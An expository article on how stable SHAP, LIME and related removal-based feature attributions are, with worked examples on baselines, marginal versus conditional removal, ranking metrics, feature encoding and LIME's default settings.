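# How robust SHAP, LIME and other removal-based feature attributions are, and how to make their rankings more reliable

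## What removal-based attributions compute and why their rankings can change

A feature attribution method explains a trained machine-learning model's output for a particular input by giving each feature a score that represents how much it contributed to that output. A feature is a single input variable, such as an applicant's age or the size of a loan. Removal-based methods compute these scores by removing features in various combinations and recording how the output changes. The best known are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced.

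Most people look at the top-ranked features rather than the scores. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a loan applicant whom a credit-risk model rejects with high confidence. SHAP ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration highest. When the same software runs again on the same model and application, the top three features are her savings, her checking account and her credit history, even though the model's prediction hasn't changed. Alice might conclude from the first list that she should ask for a smaller loan when she reapplies, and from the second that she should save more first.

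A program with no bugs can produce both lists. Understanding how requires knowing what the scores measure.

### Taking features away

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, analysed 26 published methods and found that each can be described by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure when they are removed, and how to summarise the results as an explanation. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others. A method's name doesn't always specify all three choices, so two analysts can both report SHAP values after removing features in different ways.

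Some notation helps here. Let $f$ be the model, which takes $d$ features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number, say the probability that the applicant will default. Let $D$ be the set of all features and $S$ any subset of them. One would like to know what the model outputs when it has only the features in $S$. Most models cannot run with blanks in the input, so the method has to put something in the gaps, and it usually averages over several fillings. The result is the coalition value of $S$:

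$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $x_S$ holds Alice's real values for the features in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ holds replacement values for the other features. $v(D)$ is the model's output for Alice with all features present, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the model's average output, with none present. The word "coalition" comes from game theory, where the features would be players and $v(S)$ the winnings of a team.

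The removal technique is the rule for choosing replacement values. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) focuses on three. Suppose the method has to remove the duration of Alice's large loan but keep its size. Baseline removal uses one fixed duration, such as zero or the average. Marginal removal draws durations at random from all past applicants, including people who borrowed small sums for a few months. Conditional removal draws durations only from applicants who borrowed about as much as Alice. The rows that supply the replacement values are called the background data, and using 100 rows is common in practice.

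In Alice's case, the relevant behaviour is the model's prediction for one person. Other methods in the framework track the model's error, on one example or over a whole dataset, so they identify which features make the model accurate.

### From coalition values to one score per feature

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalition values. The German Credit data used in Alice's example has 16 features and so 65,536 coalition values, too many for a person to read. A summary technique is a formula that condenses these values into one score per feature.

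The simplest is leave-one-out. It compares the full input with the input minus a single feature:

$$\phi_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value, which SHAP uses, looks at what feature $i$ adds to every possible subset of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

If we add features one at a time, the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the change from adding feature $i$, averaged over all possible orders.

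The Banzhaf value averages the same changes but gives every subset equal weight:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

LIME fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for many such partly removed inputs and reports its coefficients as the scores.

A small case can be worked by hand. Take the model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, the input $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$. The four coalition values are

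- $v(\emptyset) = 0$
- $v(\{1\}) = 2$
- $v(\{2\}) = 1$
- $v(\{1,2\}) = 3$

If $x_1$ enters first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and $x_2$ then raises it from 2 to 3. If $x_2$ enters first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and $x_1$ then raises it from 1 to 3. In both orders $x_1$ adds 2 and $x_2$ adds 1, so the Shapley values are $(2, 1)$. They add up to 3, the difference between the model's output and the output when neither feature is known.

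Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value also give $(2,1)$ here, because the model is a plain sum and each feature's contribution doesn't depend on which other features are present. When features interact, the formulas can give different attributions. An example is $f = x_1 x_2 x_3 + 0.3\,x_4$ at $(1,1,1,1)$, with a baseline of zeros. The first three features affect the output only when all three are present.

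| Summary technique | Score of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ (each) | Score of $x_4$ | Place of $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.3 | last |
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.3 | last |
| Banzhaf value | 0.25 | 0.3 | first |

With the same model, input and baseline, $x_4$ moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Leave-one-out also has trouble with features that duplicate each other. If the model uses the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and both equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though together they may decide the outcome. Covert and colleagues warn about this for groups of correlated features. They prefer the Shapley value, chiefly because it is the only one of the three whose scores always add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. This property is useful for dividing a prediction among features, but it is a weaker reason to choose the Shapley value when the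 goal is only to find which feature comes first. Covert and colleagues also acknowledge that another property of the Banzhaf value may suit some uses better.

### Two meanings of "consistency"

The literature on SHAP makes much of a property called consistency, and the word invites a misunderstanding. In Lundberg and Lee it is an axiom about what happens when the model changes. Let $v$ and $v'$ be the coalition values of two models for the same input. If

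$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \quad \text{for every } S,$$

then feature $i$ must score at least as high under the second model as under the first. In words, a feature's score may not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every subset.

Popular scores for decision trees violate this property. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two small trees that predict a patient's risk from fever and cough. Model A outputs 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10. Cough matters more in B than in A, so the tree for B splits on cough first, while the tree for A splits on fever first.

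The Saabas method, an unpublished heuristic, follows a patient's path down the tree and credits each split with the change in the average output. In this example, the four combinations of symptoms are equally common and the patient has both symptoms. In model A, the average starts at 20, rises to 40 at the fever split and reaches 80 at the cough split, so cough gets 40 points. In model B, the average starts at 25, rises to 50 at the cough split and ends at 90, so cough gets only 25. Cough is more important in model B, but its score is lower only because its split is higher in the tree. The Shapley value of cough for the same patient correctly rises from 30 to 35.

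Two standard measures of a feature's importance over the whole dataset also fail on this pair of trees. Gain is the total reduction in error from a feature's splits, and with squared error, cough's gain falls from 800 to 625. The number of splits on cough falls from two to one. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) attributes the Saabas failure to a general bias that gives splits near the root much less credit than splits near the leaves.

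The Shapley value is the only additive attribution that satisfies consistency, local accuracy (the scores add up to the prediction), missingness (a feature already absent from the input scores zero) and symmetry (interchangeable features score the same). Lundberg and Lee thought symmetry was redundant and stated the theorem with only the first three properties, but that version is false. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample with two features. Let $v(\emptyset) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 3$, and score the features by always removing feature 1 first and then feature 2. Feature 1 gets $3 - 1 = 2$ and feature 2 gets $1 - 0 = 1$. This rule satisfies the first three properties but gives different scores to two features that play identical roles.

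The gap is easy to repair, and the repair does not affect SHAP because Shapley values are symmetric. But the gap matters for rankings. Consistency alone does not make it meaningful to compare one feature's score with another's, although Lundberg and colleagues argue that consistency is what makes such comparisons meaningful. If we raise $v(\{2\})$ in the counterexample from 1 to 1.1, feature 2 contributes more than feature 1 whether it enters first or second, yet the fixed-order rule still gives feature 2 the lower score, 1.1 against 1.9.

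In everyday speech, a consistent method gives the same answer twice. A better word for that property is "stability", which means how little the scores or their order change when something that should not matter changes. Stability and Lundberg and Lee's consistency axiom don't guarantee each other. Counting the splits in a finished tree gives the same result every time but violates the axiom. Alice got two different lists from the Shapley value, even though it satisfies the axiom. A proof that SHAP is consistent in Lundberg and Lee's sense is therefore not evidence that a rerun will return the same top three features.

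### What can change a ranking

Feature rankings can change with the values used to fill in removed features. For a linear model with marginal removal, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average in the background data. In the earlier example, $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at $(1,1)$, a baseline of zeros gives scores of 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. With background data in which $x_1$ averages 0.8 and $x_2$ averages 0.2, the scores become $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ and $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. The order flips because Alice's $x_1$ is close to the background average, while her $x_2$ is far from it. Each ranking is correct for its own baseline and neither involves randomness, so drawing more samples would not make them agree.

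Rankings can also change because of random sampling. An exact calculation for Alice with 100 background rows would take 65,536 subsets times 100 rows, or about 6.5 million runs of the model. Software therefore samples, and Hwang and colleagues allowed at most 1,024 subsets per explanation. The resulting scores are estimates with sampling noise, which is the variation that comes only from using a finite number of draws. This noise can come from the choice of subsets or the choice of background rows. The choice of rows also affects the fill-in values, because a fresh sample of 100 rows is a slightly different background. The resulting change in scores counts as noise if the target is the score relative to all of the training data, and in that case using more rows will shrink it.

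A small change in the input can also change the ranking. With the baseline back at zero, the same linear model gives scores of 2 and 1.9 at the input $(1, 1.9)$, and of 2 and 2.1 at $(1, 2.1)$. The second score rises by only 0.2, but the ranking reverses. The smaller the gap between neighbouring scores, the smaller the change needed to reorder them. Lin and colleagues prove limits on how much the scores can change when the input or the model changes slightly, but these limits guarantee a stable ranking only where the gaps are large enough.

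Retraining the model can also change the rankings, most of all when features are collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of the other. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every row of the data. Then $2x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2$ make identical predictions for every real applicant, and training may produce either. With a baseline of zeros, their attributions at $(1,1)$ are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The explanation changes because the models differ, even if their accuracy is identical. Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explainer's seed separately on four datasets. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, while resampling the explanation caused more on the two large ones, with about 45,000 rows each. They caution that their set-up does not isolate every source of randomness inside the explainer,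 so the comparison is only a rough guide to where an analyst should look first.

Finally, the choice of method can change the ranking, as it did when $x_4$ moved from last place to first. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, observe that the popular methods disagree on the same model and input and that the field has no agreed account of a correct explanation. They also doubt that axioms will supply one. They prove that, for a smooth model, any method satisfying three common axioms and a continuity condition must give attributions close to the gradient multiplied by the input, within a bound that depends on how curved the model is. They take this as a sign that the axioms are too restrictive. That conclusion is open to dispute, since the bound is loose for a strongly curved model and the gradient multiplied by the input is a reasonable attribution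 for a nearly linear one. But there is still no agreed standard for choosing between methods that disagree, so an analyst has to justify the choice by what the ranking is for.

### Measuring how far two rankings differ

To say that a ranking changed "a lot" one needs a measure, and the choice of measure can hide the change. Three are in common use. All of them start by putting the features in order, usually by the absolute size of their scores. (For Alice this is already a decision. A feature that pushed strongly towards approval ranks high by absolute size, and it is no reason for a refusal.)

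Spearman correlation compares the position of every feature in the two lists. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two positions and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

Top-$k$ Jaccard distance looks only at which features make the first $k$ places. If $T$ and $T'$ are the two sets of top features,

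$$J = 1 - \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T \cup T'|}$$

It is 0 when the sets match and 1 when they have nothing in common. For $k = 3$, its only possible values are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

Rank-biased overlap goes down both lists together and gives the top places the most weight. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of features that the first $\ell$ places of the two lists have in common. In the version that Hwang and colleagues use,

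$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1} A_\ell + p^d, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{1}{d}$$

It is 1 for identical rankings. A difference in first place lowers every $A_\ell$ until both lists include both first-place features, and the earliest terms have the largest weights.

Suppose a first run ranks five features in the order credit amount, existing credit lines, loan duration, savings, checking account. A second run returns the same list except that loan duration and savings have swapped. Two features have moved by one place each, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$, which most people would call excellent agreement. But an applicant who receives three reasons now hears about her savings and no longer hears about the loan's duration. The top-three Jaccard distance is 0.5. Spearman correlation cannot distinguish this swap from any other swap of neighbours:

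| Places that swap | Spearman | Top-3 Jaccard distance | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.97 |

No single column is enough, because Jaccard distance changes when the applicant's list of reasons changes but not when only her main reason does. Rank-biased overlap is very sensitive to a change in first place and barely sensitive to one in third. Jaccard distance is the measure to use if a lender sends out three reasons in no particular order, but if the order matters, rank-biased overlap is needed as well.

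Spearman correlation is even more misleading for longer lists. Alice's data has 16 features. If the top three trade places with the next three and the other ten stay where they are, all of the applicant's reasons change, so the Jaccard distance is 1. Rank-biased overlap is 0.79. The Spearman correlation is 0.92, higher than for a single swap of neighbours in the list of five.

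## Choosing how missing features are filled in

One source of disagreement is the choice of values that stand in for missing features, which an analyst can settle before running anything. The table shows the options for Alice's application, assuming 1,024 feature subsets and 100 background rows.

| Removal technique | What replaces a missing loan duration | What the scores explain | Runs of the model |
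|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One fixed duration | Why her output differs from that of one reference applicant | 1,024 |
| Marginal | Durations of past applicants in general | Why her output differs from the average, if one could set each input separately | 102,400 |
| Conditional | Durations of applicants who resemble her in the known features | How far learning each value shifts the prediction one would expect | 102,400 with 100 draws per subset, plus the work of estimating those draws |

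Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional removal "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of possible inputs that real data occupy.

Programs that compute SHAP values don't all fill in missing features the same way. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional removal, but KernelSHAP, their algorithm for any type of model, draws its replacements from the marginal distribution. The version for decision trees has a "path-dependent" setting, which estimates conditional averages from the training rows in each leaf. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested that setting in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* and found that its scores roughly followed the marginal ones.

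### Moving the baseline

The ranking for $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at $(1,1)$ flipped earlier when the baseline values of both features changed, but changing one is enough. If the baseline moves from $(0,0)$ to $(0.8, 0)$, the first feature's score falls from 2 to $2 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.4$ while the second's stays at 1. The order reverses once the baseline for $x_1$ passes 0.5. The total also falls, from 3 to 1.4, because the scores add up to the output at $(1,1)$ minus the output at the baseline, which rises from 0 to 1.6.

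A baseline therefore needs a justification, and the fact that zero was the software's default is a weak one. For a refused loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest a baseline that copies her own values for anything she cannot change, such as her age. Those features then score exactly zero, so the explanation includes only things she could act on. They admit that choosing a baseline is an extra burden, and that sometimes no baseline is more compelling than another.

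One can average Shapley values over many baselines. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that using each background row as the baseline in turn and averaging the results gives the marginal Shapley value. Averaging the rows first and using the mean as a single baseline gives the same result for linear models, but not in general. For example, for $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with background rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, using each row in turn and averaging gives each feature 0.25, while using the mean row, $(0.5, 0.5)$, gives each feature 0.375.

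### Giving credit to an unused feature

The difference between marginal and conditional removal is easiest to see in a model that ignores one of its inputs. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$ and we want to explain its output at $(1,1)$, where the two features are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation $r$.

With marginal removal, knowing $x_2$ reveals nothing about the replacement for $x_1$, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$ and the scores are $(1, 0)$. With conditional removal, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to $r$. The coalition values are

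$$v(\emptyset) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = 1, \quad v(\{2\}) = r, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1,$$

and averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - r) = 1 - \tfrac r2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(r - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac r2.$$

At $r = 0.9$ the scores are 0.55 and 0.45, so a feature that has no effect on the model's output gets nearly half the credit.

An unused feature can even outrank a used one. If we add a third feature, independent of the others, so that $f = x_1 + 0.3x_3$, then at $(1,1,1)$ marginal removal gives attributions of $(1, 0, 0.3)$ and conditional removal gives $(0.55, 0.45, 0.3)$, which ranks the unused $x_2$ second.

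This result is consistent with the Shapley value's rule that a feature which adds nothing scores zero, because the rule concerns coalition values and here $x_2$ adds 0.9 to the empty coalition. The rule does not guarantee a zero score for a feature that the model ignores. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this point with a similar example.

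### Inputs that could not exist

Marginal and baseline removal avoid this odd result, but they combine Alice's values with someone else's, which can produce a combination that no applicant could have. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. If a method keeps $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$ but draws $x_3$ from another row, $x_3$ will almost never be 6. The training data contained no rows with such a mismatch, so the model's output is an extrapolation, which is then used to compute the scores.

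Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional removal on synthetic data for which they knew the correct explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a detector that separated outliers from normal points perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five highest scores. Marginal removal failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal failed far less often. Marginal removal made these errors because it splices values from a random row into a point, and the detector often classifies a normal point altered this way as an outlier.

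The experiment favours conditional removal in two ways. First, a point was an outlier only if it broke the correlations between features, and most prediction tasks do not depend on that alone. Second, Frye and colleagues drew replacements from the exact distribution that generated the data, which an analyst with real data has to estimate. The experiment still shows that marginal scores can be badly wrong even when the model is perfectly accurate on real inputs.

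*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, but on inputs unlike any in training, the output depends partly on the random starting weights and on settings the designer chose for other reasons. In an extreme case, someone trains a language model to classify single words, then explains its output by replacing the word with a special mask token. The token never appeared in that training, so the output for it has little to do with what the model learned from the task.

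One study compared five ways of removing words from text by measuring how far accuracy fell when words were removed at random. Accuracy fell least when words were replaced with the mask token or hidden from the network's attention mechanism. Replacing words with a vector of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model, the nearest equivalent of conditional removal, regularly lowered it by over 10 points more than the best method. A plausible substitute can also be evidence for the wrong answer, so this result doesn't show that the filled-in text is unlike the model's training data.

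Their remedy is to change the model by adding, for every training example, a copy with most of the words removed, so that partly blank inputs are no longer new to it. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on partly blank inputs by up to 22.9 points. It's a good option for anyone who controls the training, but it doesn't help an outside auditor who has to explain a finished model.

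### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that a feature the model doesn't use should never get credit. They distinguish an applicant's real attributes from the numbers entered into the program. In the world, income may affect savings or the other way round, but inside the program only the entered numbers cause the output. To find the effect of some of those numbers, one should set them and let the rest vary as they normally do, without adjusting the rest to match the values that were set. Averaging the output over the rest in this way is marginal removal. On this view, KernelSHAP's shortcut is right and its official definition is wrong, so researchers who try to approximate the conditional version better are making SHAP worse.

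They support the argument with simulations on linear models, in which marginal scores came much closer to the truth than conditional ones. But they define the truth as the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, which is the formula for the marginal score. The simulations therefore show only how much the two techniques differ, and the case for marginal scores depends on the causal argument.

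Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from axioms. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional removal gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They argue that such a score could make a lender's model appear to use a legally forbidden feature when it doesn't. They also prove that the baseline Shapley value is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms about the model itself, including a zero score for unused features. But the theorem takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't help choose between the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(0.8,0)$.

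The case for conditional removal goes back to Aas, Jullum and Løland. *shapr* (2025), which describes R and Python software for conditional Shapley values, credits them with first identifying the problem dependent features cause and proposing a way to handle it. Frye and colleagues add that if a model predicts as well as the data allow, its conditional coalition value for a set of features is the true probability of the outcome given those features. The scores then describe which features are informative about the outcome, whatever formula the model uses.

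One test of this used survey data, with ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs as features to predict whether a person had taken LSD. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so it was possible to train a separate model on each one and measure how much accuracy each feature added. Averaged over the dataset, the original model's conditional scores agreed with these measurements, but its marginal scores did not. Conditional removal also gives the same scores to two models that make the same predictions on all real data, while marginal removal may not.

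Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because they think each side's criticism of the other is right. They object that marginal removal can give the model impossible inputs, and that conditional removal makes the ranking depend on which features the analyst chooses to list. For example, let $f = 0.6A + B$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent, have mean 0 and both equal 1 for the person in question. $B$ scores 1 and $A$ scores 0.6. Suppose we add a column $C$ that is an exact copy of $B$ and that the model ignores. Under conditional removal, $B$ and $C$ now score 0.5 each, so $A$ moves into first place with its score unchanged, even though neither the model nor the person has changed.

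They also raise an objection that applies to every technique. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, all of them get the same score, whatever their values. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(10, 0.1)$, each feature scores 0.5. This result is defensible because replacing either feature with its average makes the product zero, but it will mislead a reader who expects the larger number to matter more.

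The best-known reply is that marginal and conditional removal suit different purposes. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) recommend marginal removal for understanding a particular model, and conditional removal for learning about the world through the model.

For the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one by one in ranked order, to see how quickly the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal removal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was largely guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. But it does confirm that applicants who followed conditional scores would change things that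 make no difference to the decision.

The other example used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes, because those scores gave some credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped.

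This reply is partly persuasive, because much of the dispute is about what people want to know, which proof can't settle. But it doesn't address Kumar and colleagues' point about redundant columns. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a mortality model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list of features to explain, it received credit and the other features' scores fell. Anyone who reports conditional scores therefore has to justify the list of features as well as the technique.

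As a compromise between marginal and conditional removal, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes setting inputs as in marginal removal but evaluating the model only at points within the region of real data. This is meant to avoid impossible inputs without crediting a feature merely because it is correlated with another. The analyst has to decide where that region ends.

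### What conditional removal costs

Exact conditional scores require a separate distribution for each of the $2^d$ subsets of features. One way to estimate each distribution is to average over the past applicants who share Alice's known values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this gives every feature the same score if no other applicant has exactly Alice's value for any feature. Once any feature is known, the only match is Alice herself, so the first feature to enter gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders divides it equally. One can accept near matches instead, but the scores in the diabetes example changed with how close a match had to be.

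The alternatives need a model of the data. Aas and colleagues' methods include assuming a Gaussian distribution and weighting past rows by their similarity to the case being explained. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large networks pre-trained on many tables. Frye and colleagues trained a generative model to produce realistic replacement values. As a separate approach, they also trained a surrogate, a second predictor that takes a partly blank input and predicts the original model's output. The surrogate needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision.

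Helpfully, one can check such estimates without knowing the true distribution. The average squared gap between the model's full output and the estimated coalition value is smallest when the estimate equals the conditional average. On the drug survey, where Frye and colleagues could calculate the best possible figure, the results were

- best possible: 0.0436
- surrogate: 0.0441
- generative model: 0.0536
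- marginal removal: 0.0634

Analysts who report conditional scores should also report this error. If an estimator's error is no lower than that of marginal removal, there is little reason to trust that its scores are conditional.

Conditional scores can also take a long time to compute. For the gene data, Chen and colleagues needed six hours on a laptop to estimate them, even with a linear model and a Gaussian assumption. Marginal removal took seconds and recovered the true genes about as well once they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. Lin and colleagues prove that conditional scores also have a weaker guarantee of stability under small changes in the input when features are dependent.

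### How the features are encoded

The choice of how to represent a feature can also change the scores, such as whether a person's age is entered as 34, as "under 50" or as the middle of a ten-year band. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 30-year-old loan applicant. If 30 is unusually young for the dataset, replacing it with another applicant's age tends to change the output. If the feature is "under 50" and most applicants are under 50, the replacement is usually the same as the original, so age seems to matter less.

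Grouping a feature's values can greatly change its importance score. In US census data, grouping age into 12 bands cut its score for one person from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first place to fifth, with the same model and explainer. Retraining the model on grouped ages moved age by up to 20 places for some people, and where age had been the top feature, it often fell by three to five places. In a second dataset, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. A lender could use such choices to hide its reliance on a protected feature.

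The dataset has only eight features, so a move of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts each category of a feature, such as each occupation, as a separate entry. Many of those places may be held by entries that hardly matter.

A later controlled study, Patel's *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), found much less disturbance. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and then left it unchanged. Each of the 12 features had a single place in the ranking. Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of its band, using three, five or ten bands of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time. The background was 40 real rows, because cluster centres would have included people with no occupation.

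Patel also reran each explanation on unchanged data with a different random seed to measure sampling noise. Under all six groupings, KernelSHAP's score for age changed by between 2.4 and 59 times this noise. With three bands of equal width, the median change was 0.0215, about two percentage points of predicted probability, compared with 0.00036 from rerunning. LIME's score for age changed by more than its own noise under only two groupings, partly because LIME's noise was larger. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people.

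The rankings barely changed. The median Spearman correlation between the original and the new ranking was never below 0.979. With 12 features, 0.993 means that two adjacent features have swapped places, and 0.979 can mean that one feature has passed two others. The median overlap of the top three was complete under every grouping. That still allows nearly half of the comparisons to differ, so Patel's conclusion that the top of the ranking never moves is too strong. The study also covers only one dataset, one feature and one type of model. But it is good evidence that a coarser encoding can change a score greatly without changing the typical person's top three.

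Hwang, Bell and colleagues reported the largest changes in rank, while Patel reported medians. The studies also used different models and counted categories differently. Nobody has yet tested which of these differences explains the gap between their results. Until someone does, an analyst who plans to publish a ranking should repeat it with at least one other reasonable encoding.

Patel also proves that, for KernelSHAP, explaining the model with grouped ages is mathematically identical to explaining the original model at the grouped age, with grouped ages in the background data. Grouping a feature therefore changes both the input and the background values used to fill in missing features.

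### Matching the technique to the use

If a refused applicant such as Alice wants to know what to change, the lender should use baseline or marginal removal, because neither gives credit to features the model doesn't use, and changing those wouldn't help her. If the baseline is a typical approved applicant with Alice's age and other fixed attributes copied in, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for her and its output for that baseline. Another baseline could reverse the ranking, so the lender should state which one it used and why.

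For a developer who wants to know which inputs affect a model's output, marginal removal with real background rows is the natural default. It can create impossible inputs, and this risk grows as the features become more strongly correlated. When features are independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same scores, so a large gap between them is a warning that the ranking depends on how the analyst treats correlation. A developer who can retrain the model can reduce the problem by training it on partly blank inputs as well, so that it learns to handle missing features.

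An auditor who suspects that a model relies indirectly on a feature left out of its inputs may prefer conditional removal. If the lender has left out sex, the marginal score for sex is zero by construction, but a conditional score can show that the remaining inputs carry the same information, as it did for body mass index. A nonzero conditional score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model relies on the feature, since the unused feature in $f = x_1$ scored 0.45 only because it was correlated with $x_1$.

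For a scientist looking for genes to test in the laboratory, missing a relevant gene because the model used a correlated one instead is the more serious mistake. Conditional removal and an elastic net with marginal removal both guard against this. The elastic net is the better starting point when a linear model fits the data well.

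## Setting up LIME and understanding why it disagrees with SHAP

The choice of replacement values matters as much for LIME as for SHAP. A LIME user also has to choose how to divide numerical features into ranges, how much weight to give distant points and how many features to report, and any of these choices can change the ranking.

### How LIME computes its scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. The linear model that it fits is known as a surrogate, because it stands in for the original model near one input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the standard Python package does by default with numerical features. For Alice's loan application, the steps are:

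1. Cut each feature's range at the quartiles of the training data, which gives four bins. Alice's loan might fall in the bin for the largest quarter of loans.
2. Create 5,000 artificial applicants. For each feature, pick one of the four bins at random, then draw a value inside it from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.
3. Record each artificial applicant as a row of ones and zeros, where $z_j = 1$ if feature $j$ is in the same bin as Alice's value.
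4. Run the model on the artificial applicants' actual values, and weight each one by how many bins it shares with Alice.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, with the ones and zeros as its inputs, and report the largest coefficients.

The weight comes from a distance kernel. If $m$ of the $d$ features lie outside Alice's bins, the weight is

$$\pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

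where $\nu$ is the kernel width, by default $\sqrt{0.75d}$. The coefficients then minimise a weighted sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(z_i)\Big(f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

At the default width, the default penalty of $\lambda = 1$ has little effect on a fit to 5,000 points. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the list short by selecting $K$ features with the lasso and then refitting only those features' coefficients.

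Each coefficient belongs to a statement such as "the loan is in the largest quarter", and not to the size of the loan as such. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough points and no penalty or feature selection, the coefficients settle on fixed values. Their formula rearranges to

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f \mid z_j = 0],$$

the kernel-weighted average output when feature $j$ is in Alice's bin, minus the average when it is outside. So LIME removes a feature by moving it to another bin. Because the program draws each feature separately, this is close to marginal removal and can produce the same impossible applicants.

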